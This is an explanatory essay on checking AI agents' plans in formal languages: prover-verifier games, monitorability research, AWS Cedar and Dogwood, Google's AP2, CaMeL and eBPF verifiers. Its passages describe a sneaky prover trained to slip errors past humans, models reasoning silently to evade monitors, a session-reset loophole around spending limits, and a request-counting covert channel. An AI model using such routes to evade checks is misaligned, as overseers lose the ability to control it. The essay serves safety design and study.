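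The remedy was a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The researchers then train a new verifier on a mixture that includes these solutions, so that it learns to catch the latest errors, and start another round. They prove that, for idealised provers, the game is stable exactly when the helpful prover is always right and the verifier accepts its solutions and no incorrect ones, though real models only approximate this.

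A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but training became unstable when it had only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions stayed hard to read.

Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. But it still got fewer answers right than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the helpful prover got 60 per cent right and the correctness-only model 80 per cent.

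The sneaky prover also improved. Contractors seemed to miss more of its errors as training went on, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If the result holds up, the method also produces a model that is good at making mistakes people overlook.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the tax by asking one model both to solve the problems and to explain the solutions. Kim and Lee used separate models, a solver to find the answers and a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing those answers. The solver got 57.0 per cent of the problems right and the translator 56.9 per cent. A single model that they trained in roughly the original way got 22.3 per cent, but this result may exaggerate the tax because the model had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations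 easier to check.

The translator avoids the tax because it does not have to show how the solver reached its answer. That is acceptable in arithmetic, where a reader only needs to confirm the answer and each training problem has a known solution. Plans have no known solutions, so to train an agent to write checkable plans in English, people would have to judge whether a great many plans were acceptable. For harms that nobody can specify, those judgements would be expensive or impossible to get. Kirchner and colleagues leave training with few or no known answers to future work. In one variant, they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, though the verifier still learned from known answers. They found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions, but this too was a flawed pilot.

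### Reasoning without text

The argument from necessity holds only as long as hard tasks force models to write, and recent evidence suggests that this is changing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning. In the institute's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and recent ones more often evade a monitor that reviews only their actions, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

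In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) link a model's ability to reason without text to pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. The better a model gets at prediction, the more it can work out without writing anything down. They conclude that as developers build more intelligent models, those models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

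A clean chain of thought is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be, because the model may have done the suspicious part of its reasoning without writing it down. This is less of a problem for Kirchner and colleagues' method, since a reader can check a good proof however the model found it. But few plans come with anything like a proof. If a model can devise a subtle flaw without writing down its reasoning, its explanation may read clearly and seem correct but show no trace of the flaw.

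Evidence on whether developers can stop the decline is mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, can increase this control. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) gives some grounds for optimism. Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues added a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output, and monitorability improved in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. This training makes the written reasoning more useful, but it doesn't stop a model from also reasoning silently.

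Supporters of a general requirement can cite the trend as support, because a checker applies the same test to a plan however much reasoning the model wrote, if any. But a checker that doesn't process the reasoning will miss any evidence there that the idea for a permitted payment came from a website.

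## The case for formal statements only where actions are consequential

Under the middle position, an AI system may reason and talk in any language, but must make a formal, checkable statement before taking a consequential or irreversible action. An AI customer service agent could discuss a complaint in ordinary English and would need the restricted language only to pay a refund. Similarly, pilots and air traffic controllers use set phrases for clearances and plain language where no set phrase fits.

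Requiring formal statements only for consequential actions would avoid many of the drawbacks of a general requirement. Harmless requests wouldn't fail for lack of a proof, and developers would have less reason to interfere with a model's readable reasoning. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, takes roughly this view in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. AWS treats the language model as untrusted, but argues that because the model can affect the outside world only through tools, controls on those tools create a "safety envelope" in which the agent can operate freely. AWS rejects fixed workflows because they defeat the purpose of using a language model, and it doesn't want to rely mainly on human approval because people tire of approving things.

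### Where to draw the line

Supporters of this position still have to decide which actions need a formal statement. A program can't determine from an action alone how much harm it will do. Deleting a file is trivial if a backup exists but may be disastrous if not. In practice, a rule has to use a proxy for harm, such as the amount of money involved or the tool used, and any proxy will misclassify some actions. A $1,000 threshold would require a formal statement for a routine rent payment but not for a $50 payment to a fraudster.

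An agent that decides for itself which of its actions are consequential can skip the formal check by mistake or on purpose, so the decision has to rest on facts that the agent can't alter.

The main objection is that many harmless steps can add up to a harmful whole. If payments under $1,000 are exempt, an agent can make 20 payments of $900 and spend $18,000 without filing a formal statement. An agent restocking an office might do this in a busy week with no intent to deceive. A running total would catch this, but it works only for harms that can be added up. An agent that answers 50 innocent questions about a company's staff might give a caller enough information to impersonate one of them, and a count of the answers wouldn't show when the caller had enough.

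A general requirement has the same weakness if the agent files a separate plan for each step. It does better only when one plan covers the whole sequence, and an agent that takes new requests all day can't write such a plan.

### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover made the first AI-planned drives on another planet. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Claude their data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude studied overhead images, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and then reviewed and revised the path. It wrote the result in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had originally developed for an earlier rover mission. The commands set out waypoints, the fixed places where the rover takes up new instructions.

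Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables. According to Anthropic, this tested the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a narrower purpose, which was to make sure the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software. Either way, the simulation tested one plan in one model of the rover and did not prove that the route was safe.

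The engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view than the overhead images of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so the rover's drivers divided up that stretch of the route more precisely. This conflicts with JPL's account, in which the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. If Anthropic's more specific version is right, people improved the plan because they knew more about the ground, and checking the commands alone could not have supplied that knowledge. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

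Rover driving suits this method unusually well. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover in real time, and it needs a complete plan before it moves. A mistake can be permanent. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out. Every drive is therefore consequential, so nobody has to decide which drives need a formal plan. The engineers already used the command language and the simulation, so formal plans added little work. They estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time. The plan can also stay simple because the rover steers itself around obstacles between waypoints.

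Unlike the Mars rover, an office assistant also works among people who react to what it does. Some of the messages it reads may be attempts to manipulate it, and no one has a well-tested simulation of an office.

### Flight plans for drones, and the state of AI law

Drone operators in parts of Europe are already legally required to file plans that a machine can check. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021), which has applied since January 2023, covers U-space airspace, zones where drones may fly only with support from digital traffic services. Before each flight, the operator must send a certified service provider a request containing ten items. The "4D trajectory", the drone's path in three dimensions and in time, is the most important for the check. The others include the drone's serial number, its endurance and the emergency procedure if the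 control link fails.

The provider checks that the request is complete and correct, and compares it with any airspace restrictions. It also checks that the flight doesn't intersect any other notified flight in both space and time. Two drones may pass through the same point at 10:00 and 10:05, for example, but not at the same moment. If two requests conflict, certain special operations take priority, and otherwise the request received first does.

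When the provider accepts a request, it also sets how far the drone may stray from its plan. An operator who can't stay within those limits must request a new authorisation. The provider keeps checking existing authorisations against new restrictions and information about crewed aircraft, and can change or withdraw an authorisation if necessary, even on the day it was granted.

The request does not cover cargo or what the drone's camera will record, and it has no general field for the purpose of the flight. An operator delivering medicine and one filming through bedroom windows could file the same trajectory, and both requests would pass. Authorisation also does not guarantee that a drone will follow its plan. Drones must report their identity and position during the flight, but each country decides whether to require the service that alerts operators when a drone strays too far from its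 plan.

Under the regulation, whether a flight needs authorisation depends mainly on where it takes place. A country designates a zone after assessing the risks there, and nearly every flight in the zone needs authorisation, however harmless. The exemptions include many of the lightest drones and some flights by model aircraft clubs. Location is a crude measure of how much harm a particular flight could do, but it is easy to apply because nobody has to predict the consequences of each flight.

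The drone regulation shows that lawmakers can require formal statements of plans when the relevant part of a plan consists of positions and times. It is not an AI law, however, and it places the duty on the operator whether a person or a program chose the route. It is unconfirmed whether any AI law in force in December 2026 requires AI systems to state their plans formally. AWS presents its checks as a security measure and mentions regulatory compliance only as a reason for writing rules that people can understand.

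### Amazon's rules for tool calls

AWS's Policy service, generally available since 3 March 2026, applies a version of the middle position. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and allows or denies it under a company's rules. The rules are in Cedar, a restricted language for permissions. People can write them directly or have a language model translate them from English.

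The agent itself doesn't write Cedar. Its formal statement is the tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the values that the agent wants to pass to it. This is runtime enforcement, and in effect the gateway checks a plan with only one step. One of AWS's examples, in simplified notation, is a rule for an online shop:

```
permit ApplyBulkDiscount
when   customer_tier == "Platinum" and orderQuantity >= 50
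unless productTypes includes "limited_edition" or "seasonal_specials"
```

The gateway blocks any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. The customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model can't alter, but the quantity comes from the model's call. If a customer wanted 40 items and the agent ordered 50 to qualify for the discount, the call would satisfy the rule, which contains nothing about what the customer wanted.

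The policy language Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests. This makes decisions fast and lets a program analyse the rules before any agent acts. Suppose a shop refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition so that the refusal applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the rules more permissive, because an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule would have refused, now gets the discount. The analysis detects this change. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives this kind of comparison as one reason for adopting Cedar in OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining agents.

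AWS has also formally verified Cedar using Lean, so companies have good reason to trust the checker, but they still have to get the rules right. The analysis can find a rule that permits everything or one that contradicts itself. If someone types 5 instead of 50 in a discount rule, though, the rule is still consistent, so the analysis misses the mistake and the shop gives discounts it didn't intend.

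Because Cedar considers one request at a time, it can't stop the 20 payments of $900. In the summer of 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what an agent has already done. A rule can require an earlier approval or keep a running total below a limit. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes how easily such a rule can go wrong. An agent with a limit of $5,000 requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when the gateway checks each request, so all three go through. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and the gateway then denies the third.

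Dogwood also gives up some of what makes Cedar attractive, because AWS's analysis tools don't work on rules that refer to the past. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these rules can look back at most 24 hours and only within one session. The software that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier, and each new session restarts the count from zero. A program that opened a new session for each payment could therefore spend any amount without exceeding the limit. AWS warns customers about this loophole, but Dogwood still only partly answers the objection about harmless steps.

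In December 2026 AWS announced another service, Greenlight. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes it as using automated reasoning to block tool calls that violate a company's policies. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued at the launch that small errors compound. His arithmetic is much the same as Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for long plans, but applies to the agent's own errors instead of errors in the world model. It assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task.

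The calculation is a good reason to want checks, but it doesn't show how many errors they would catch. Researchers have tried to measure this in experiments on blocking unsafe actions. Some errors may not break any rule, such as a refund that goes to the wrong customer but is within the limit.

### Google's payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2's central element, the mandate, as a signed digital object that records what a user has authorised an agent to do. It is simple to tell which actions need a formal statement here, because AP2 covers payments and leaves the agent free to search and negotiate as it likes.

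AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* distinguishes between open and closed mandates. If the user won't be present for the purchase, the agent first drafts an open mandate, which serves as the specification and limits what the agent may buy and how it may pay. A separate interface, which must not rely on a language model, shows these limits to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. Once the agent has found something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase, and this mandate serves as the plan. The merchant then uses deterministic code to check the purchase against the limits.

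Suppose an open mandate allows one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. Buying red shoes and the socks will pass. Buying both pairs of shoes will fail, and so will buying shoes without socks, because the purchase must include every listed item and nothing else. The payment has its own mandate, which limits things like the amount and the date. A cryptographic fingerprint of the merchant's order links the two mandates, so the agent can't use approval for one order to pay for another.

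Some wishes are harder to express. One of AP2's examples is a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but AP2 has no standard limit for "close to the main stage". The agent would have to turn those words into a list of acceptable tickets, and the user would have to notice if the list was wrong. Developers can add new kinds of limit, but they must define exactly how a program should evaluate them. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the user's needs can require the user to return and confirm the purchase.

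AP2 can also limit repeated payments by setting a total budget and a maximum number of uses. To apply these limits, whoever checks the mandate must track earlier payments under it. But a user who signs ten mandates with a budget of $500 each has authorised $5,000, a total that doesn't appear in any one mandate.

### Adding a purpose to the limits

The formal limits for the concert tickets contain only part of what the user wants. Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, a 2026 workshop paper for the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, proposes keeping the rest in ordinary language. A responsible person would write a mandate in three parts: a purpose in plain language, formal limits, and guidance for borderline cases.

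In Haryanto's main example, a company's finance chief wants to keep the company solvent while protecting its employees. The formal limit requires the company to have enough money to last at least six months. Under the guidance, the agent should not rely on optimistic forecasts when the money is close to that limit. When the agent proposes an action, a program first checks it against the formal limits. If the action passes, a second language model judges it against the finance chief's purpose and the guidance. Suppose the agent recommends hiring staff and calculates that the money will last 6.1 months, but only by counting a sale that hasn't happened yet. The proposal satisfies the formal limit, but the second model could reject it or refer it to a person named in the mandate.

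The second model can't overturn a refusal by the program, so even if it judged very poorly, it couldn't approve anything the limits forbid. It is less clear how much the second model would add, because Haryanto has not built or tested the system, and the paper describes language models as unreliable judges of safety in high-stakes fields. The formal limits also depend on how well a person writes them. Haryanto gives the example of a mandate that requires enough money for 45 minutes, which would permit almost any spending.

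Any version of the middle position that refers difficult cases to people has another weakness. Haryanto imagines an attacker who sends a manager 200 legitimate but unimportant requests a day. After a week the manager starts to review them less carefully, and on the fifteenth day approves a malicious one. Classifying too many actions as consequential can therefore be dangerous as well as inconvenient.

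Haryanto also acknowledges that a series of acceptable actions can have a bad result. If an agent always recommends the low-risk choice, for instance, each recommendation could be reasonable while the organisation gradually stops innovating. Because the system would record every decision, Haryanto suggests searching that record for signs of cumulative harm, such as a steady reduction in people's options. Haryanto doesn't define how to measure such a reduction and leaves the problem to future research.

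## Why a language that says more is harder to check

When AWS let Cedar's rules refer to an agent's earlier actions, its analysis tools stopped working on those rules. Anyone who designs a plan language faces a similar trade-off, because the more an agent can express, the more possibilities a checker may have to consider. Some additions to a language create almost no extra work for the checker, while others make a general check too slow to be practical or even impossible.

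### Lists, branches and loops

The cheapest plan to check is a plain list of steps. Suppose an airline's agent must not cancel a booking until it has confirmed that the passenger hasn't flown any of the flights. The temporal logic in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) builds all its statements about time from two operators, "next" and "until", so the rule becomes "not cancel until confirm". A checker can split this rule into parts and work out whether each part is true at each step. For a plan that looks up the booking, confirms and then cancels, the results are:

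| Part of the rule | Step 1: look up | Step 2: confirm | Step 3: cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancel | no | no | yes |
| not cancel | yes | yes | no |
| confirm | no | yes | no |
| not cancel until confirm | yes | yes | no |

The checker fills in the table from the last step backwards. "Not cancel until confirm" is true at a step if the agent confirms there, or if it doesn't cancel there and the statement is true at the next step. A plan passes if the statement is true at step 1, as it is here. A plan that cancelled before confirming would fail.

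Each entry depends on only a few others, so the work is roughly the number of steps in the plan times the number of parts in the rule. Checking a 1,000-step plan against a 20-part rule takes about 20,000 simple operations, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* (2012) proves that many processors can share this work efficiently.

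Branches can make a plan take much longer to check. A plan with one yes/no branch has two possible paths, a plan with two independent branches has four, and a plan with 40 has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. A checker that examined a million paths a second would need almost 13 days to examine them all, and one more branch would double that time.

Checkers can often avoid most of this work by merging paths. For the airline rule, the checker only needs to track whether the agent has confirmed yet. If the 40 branches concern seats and meals, the paths merge after each one and the checker has little to do. Merging stops helping when later steps depend on a combination of answers. For example, if an agent cancels the booking only when the 40 yes/no answers it has collected meet some complicated condition, the checker may have to search 1.1 trillion combinations for one that triggers the cancellation.

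Loops can make a general check impossible. If a plan language allows unlimited loops, along with ordinary arithmetic and storage, a plan can carry out any computation that a computer can. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program called H could do this. Somebody could then write a second program that uses H to check the second program's own code. The second program would run forever if H predicted that it would stop, and stop if H predicted that it would run forever, so H would be wrong either way.

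The same limit applies to questions about safety. Suppose a checker could decide, for every plan, whether the plan would ever delete foo.txt. For any program P that deletes nothing, we could write a plan that runs P and then deletes foo.txt. This plan would delete the file exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve Turing's problem. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. A checker can easily tell whether a plan contains the command "delete_file", but it can't always tell whether the plan will ever run it.

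Plans in English are no easier to check than plans in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some". Levesque and Brachman (1985) point out in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that no program can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is a theorem. They add that the same difficulty applies to English and to any other language that can express at least as much.

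Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. A checker can still be safe to rely on if it rejects every plan it can't prove harmless, but it will then reject some harmless plans. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but they usually have far too many possible states for a checker to examine them all.

### Finding a plan and checking one

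Finding a plan is much harder than checking one that already exists. In STRIPS, an early planning language that strongly influenced PDDL, the world consists of facts that are true or false, and each action has preconditions and effects. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete.

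PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in PSPACE is complete if a program can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for one complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

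One difficulty is that a short problem can have a very long solution. Thirty facts can be true or false in about 1.07 billion (2^30) combinations. The shortest plan never repeats a combination, but it may still have to pass through a large share of them. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs, takes 1,073,741,823 moves with 30 discs. A checker would have to go through every move, so a plan is easy to check only relative to its length.

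Planning can remain hard even when the actions are simple. Bylander (1991) found in *Complexity Results for Planning* that the problem stays PSPACE-complete even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects. It becomes easier if actions can make facts true but never false. The shortest plan for 30 facts then has at most 30 steps, since every step has to make a new fact true. The problem is still NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check.

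Normally the agent has to find the plan and the checker only has to check it, and supporters of a general requirement rely on this difference. Branches and loops reduce it, because the checker then has to search for a path that breaks a rule. *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* (Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2008) cites a 1985 proof by Sistla and Clarke that checking a whole branching system against rules in temporal logic is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on which time operators the rules use. A smaller vocabulary doesn't help by itself. *On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables* (2017) proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete even if the rules refer to only one basic fact.

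The people who write the rules face a similar difficulty. Deciding whether any sequence of steps could satisfy a temporal rule is also PSPACE-complete, according to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*. A program may therefore check a plan against a company's rules quickly, but take too long to be practical when checking whether those rules contradict each other.

### One operator too many

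Even a small addition to a language can make checking it slow. In *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, Brachman and Levesque (1984) studied a small language for describing kinds of things. They wanted a program to decide whether one description covers another, meaning that everything that fits the second must also fit the first. Checking a plan is a similar problem, because the checker must decide whether everything the plan might do falls within what a rule permits.

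The simpler version of their language has three operators. One joins descriptions with "and", one forms phrases like "each of whose children is a doctor", and one forms phrases like "who has a child". To compare two descriptions, a program lists the parts of each and checks whether every part of the general one has a match in the specific one. The time this takes grows with the square of the descriptions' length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

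The fuller version adds one operator, which narrows a relation, so that "child" can become "rich child". Consider two descriptions, simplified from an example in the paper:

- a person each of whose children is a doctor
- a person each of whose children is rich, and each of whose rich children is a doctor

Anyone who fits the second description also fits the first. But no single part of the second matches "each of whose children is a doctor", so a program has to combine two parts to establish this. Brachman and Levesque proved that such descriptions can encode any question about whether one statement made with "and", "or" and "not" implies another, even though the description language has neither "or" nor "not". Known methods for answering such questions can take exponentially long. A full truth table for 40 basic statements has about 1.1 trillion rows, the same as the number of paths through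 the plan with 40 branches.

They called this jump a "computational cliff" and found that it is hard to predict by intuition where it occurs. The simpler language stays fast to check even with two other operators added, one for counting and one for chaining relations, which together let it describe "a person with at least two grandchildren".

Designers now seem able to trade some expressive power for speed, although earlier results suggested they couldn't. Nebel (1988) concluded that this kind of reasoning is intractable for any system with a non-trivial description language, and Schmidt-Schauss and Smolka (1991) inferred that no such trade was possible. Brandt, in *Reasoning in ELH w.r.t. General Concept Inclusion Axioms*, later showed that reasoning in a language called EL, which has "and" and a form of "some", stays fast even when people add general statements that everything of one kind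 is also of another. But adding either "or" or limits on number makes reasoning in EL intractable. A designer therefore can't judge an operator by itself, because its effect on speed depends on what else the language contains.

Levesque and Brachman explain the pattern by what a language allows people to leave unsaid. In their example, a university database lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373, so a program can find the number of courses by counting. Suppose somebody then adds that csc148 or csc149, or both, is also a computer science course, and that csc373 is the only computer science course with an odd number. There are now three courses, because csc149 is ruled out and the extra course must be csc148. But a program can no longer find this answer by counting entries and has to reason through the cases. A plan to "book one of these two flights" similarly leaves unsaid which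 flight will be booked.

### What restriction costs the writer

Levesque and Brachman cared about the worst case because other programs would depend on the answers. A mathematician may be happy to wait months for a proof, but a robot that needs to know whether it is raining can't wait indefinitely. They considered stopping the reasoning after a fixed time, but objected that nobody could then specify clearly which answers the system would give.

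Doyle and Patil reply in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (1991) that restricting the language moves the burden to its users, who must say things clumsily or not at all. The restricted languages of the time had no "or", so they couldn't define a legally employable person in the United States, who must be old enough and either a citizen or a legal immigrant. They also had no "not", so they couldn't define an unemployed person.

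Users could still enter such a concept as a bare name without a definition, but the system then couldn't reason about what it meant. When researchers rewrote a medical diagnosis program in NIKL, one of these languages, the system could classify fewer than a third of the program's concepts, even though the designers had restricted the language to speed up classification.

The diagnosis program and another medical program had originally shared tools because both represented cause and effect in the same way. NIKL couldn't express everything they needed, so the people who translated them invented different workarounds, which made the two programs incompatible. NIKL also accepted some declarations that its classifier ignored. A user could declare that "happy" and "unhappy" were separate and together covered every emotional state, but the system would still treat "unhappy" as meaning the same as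 "emotional state". This would be dangerous in a plan language, because a reader could mistake a declaration that the checker had ignored for a safeguard.

Doyle and Patil would provide a fully expressive language and accept that the system will sometimes fail to reach a conclusion. They also suggest limiting troublesome constructions instead of banning them. For example, English allows clauses inside other clauses, but speakers lose track after three or four levels, so the construction stays manageable in practice.

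Both arguments have merit, but neither applies to plans unchanged. The theorems hold, and a designer who ignores them may build a checker that never finishes. Still, the worst case matters less for a plan checker than for the robot at the door, because a checker that reaches its limit can reject the plan. This wastes time and some useful plans, but it doesn't let a dangerous plan through. The tolerance that Doyle and Patil recommend can therefore extend only to safe plans that the checker fails to recognise. The checker must never pass an unsafe plan because it didn't finish reasoning.

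Their complaint about expressivity applies more to rules than to plans. A plan to delete two files doesn't need to define employability, but company policies are full of alternatives and exceptions. The table method works easily for rules containing "or" and "not" as long as the plan is a plain list, so a designer can keep plans simple and allow much more complex rules. This doesn't solve the problem of bare names, such as the summarising step in Meijer's email plan.

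### How Linux checks programs

Linux has used a compromise of this kind for years. Its eBPF technology lets people add small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. A verifier therefore checks each program before the kernel runs it, which is much the same problem as checking an AI's plan before the AI carries it out.

The verifier tracks the range of values each variable could have throughout a program. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* gives the example of a value between 10 and 30 that reaches a branch testing whether it is greater than 20. The verifier makes one record for 10 to 20 and another for 21 to 30, and follows each in turn. It skips a path when it has already covered an equivalent situation, and it rejects the program if it would have to examine more than a million instructions.

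For years the verifier also rejected every program that contained a loop, so repeated steps had to be written out in full. Corbet (2018) wrote in *Bounded loops in BPF programs* that this worked but excluded "a wide range of useful programs". Starovoitov (2019) changed the kernel's code in *bpf* so that the verifier simulates every round of a loop instead. A loop that runs 100 times, with 20 instructions and a few branches, uses a few thousand of the verifier's limit of one million instructions.

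Doyle and Patil wanted this sort of limit instead of a ban. The limit doesn't avoid Rice's theorem, because the verifier still rejects any program it can't finish examining. A loop that only counts to a million would exceed the limit, even though it is certain to stop.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that is rejected for a different reason. The program writes two pieces of data, one after the other, into a space of 800 bytes. The second piece may use only the space the first leaves, so if the first takes 300 bytes, the second can take at most 500. The program can never overrun the space, but the verifier tracks the two sizes separately, each as a range from 0 to 800. It adds the maximums, gets 1,600 and rejects the program. To accept it, the verifier would need a richer way to describe the program, one that could express that the two sizes never add up to more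 than 800.

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines 72 changes developers made to safe programs because the verifier rejected them. The most common remedy, in 27 cases, was to split or simplify the program. The developers of one tool had to divide it into seven programs when two would have been enough, and to limit how much data it could handle. Jia and colleagues searched for such cases, so their count doesn't show how often the verifier rejects safe programs. The cases do show programmers having to express things clumsily, much as Doyle and Patil described.

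Splitting works here because the verifier mainly looks for dangers like stray memory access, which it can check for in each piece separately. Splitting would work poorly for a plan with a limit on total spending, because that limit applies to all the pieces together.

Developers can also respond to a restrictive language by moving work outside it. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) warns that kernel developers have added unverified functions that eBPF programs can call to do what they otherwise couldn't express, and that these functions bypass the safety guarantees. An AI agent could bypass checks in a similar way if its plan language were so narrow that developers gave it a general-purpose tool for everything else.

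A newer proposal keeps the verifier simple and requires a proof only when the verifier cannot resolve a question itself. In the design Sun (2025) describes in *bpf*, the kernel sends the question to an ordinary program outside it, which does the hard reasoning and returns a proof. A checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel then checks each step of the proof. With this help, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The longest proofs were about 8 megabytes, but the checker needed only around three seconds for them.

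Safety then depends on the checker, and a proof checker can contain serious mistakes even when it is far simpler than the program that finds the proofs. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in this one, some of which let it accept proof steps without checking them, and showed that an attacker could forge a proof to get an unsafe program through. They wrote a replacement and proved it correct in Lean. The new checker accepts every valid proof in their tests that the old one accepted, rejects the forgeries and runs 1.3 times as fast inside the kernel.

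If an AI writes the program, it can also do the tedious rewriting, though not yet reliably. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), a model given one attempt at each of 75 rejected programs repaired 22. The verifier's error message marks where checking stopped, which can be far from where the program lost the information needed for a proof. When a tool showed the model where that information was lost, the model repaired 38. A plan checker with clear error messages could therefore spare agents and their users some of the extra work a restricted language creates.

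### Plans in restricted Python

Some designers of AI agents would rather restrict a familiar programming language than invent a small one. One example is CaMeL, a system that protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in emails or documents. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a plan in a limited form of Python, and a separate model handles the untrusted text.

Tallam and Miller (2025) argue in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that this limited Python is still hard to analyse before it runs. They blame three features that they think it inherits from the full language. The first is dynamic typing, which lets a variable hold different kinds of data at different times, so a variable called "recipient" might contain one address or a list of 500. The second is reflection, which lets a program inspect and change its own workings. With full reflection, a plan could assemble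 a tool's name while running, so a checker reading the plan beforehand couldn't tell whether a step would send a file or delete it. The third is exceptions, Python's way of handling errors, which turn any step that might fail into a hidden branch. Forty such steps add 40 places where the plan could take a different course.

Loops can cause trouble even if they always stop. In another of their examples, a plan reads a secret number and repeats a harmless request that many times. The plan never sends the number to anyone, but whoever receives the requests can learn it by counting them.

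Tallam and Miller, who work at a small security company, propose a purpose-built language instead. It would have bounded loops, simple conditions, no reflection, and labels that mark which data may go where. They haven't built it, so they can't show how many useful plans it would exclude. CaMeL also needs such a language less urgently than they suggest, because it checks each tool call against its rules while the plan runs, although these checks can't undo earlier steps.

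## What happens when AI agents are held to checked plans

An agent held to a checked plan must work out a good plan, write it in the restricted language, often commit to it before seeing all the relevant data, and recover when the checker rejects something. Researchers have tested these demands separately, and the results depend heavily on the model and on what help the agent got after a rejection.

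### Strict formats and reasoning

Early experiments suggested that strict formats make language models worse at reasoning. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues compared answers in ordinary text with answers in JSON, a notation that arranges data in labelled fields, and in two similar formats. On school arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76 per cent right in ordinary text but only 49 per cent when it had to fill in specified JSON fields. Formatting errors can't explain the difference, because a program could read nearly all of the model's JSON replies. When the researchers asked for JSON without specifying the fields, the model got 75 per cent right.

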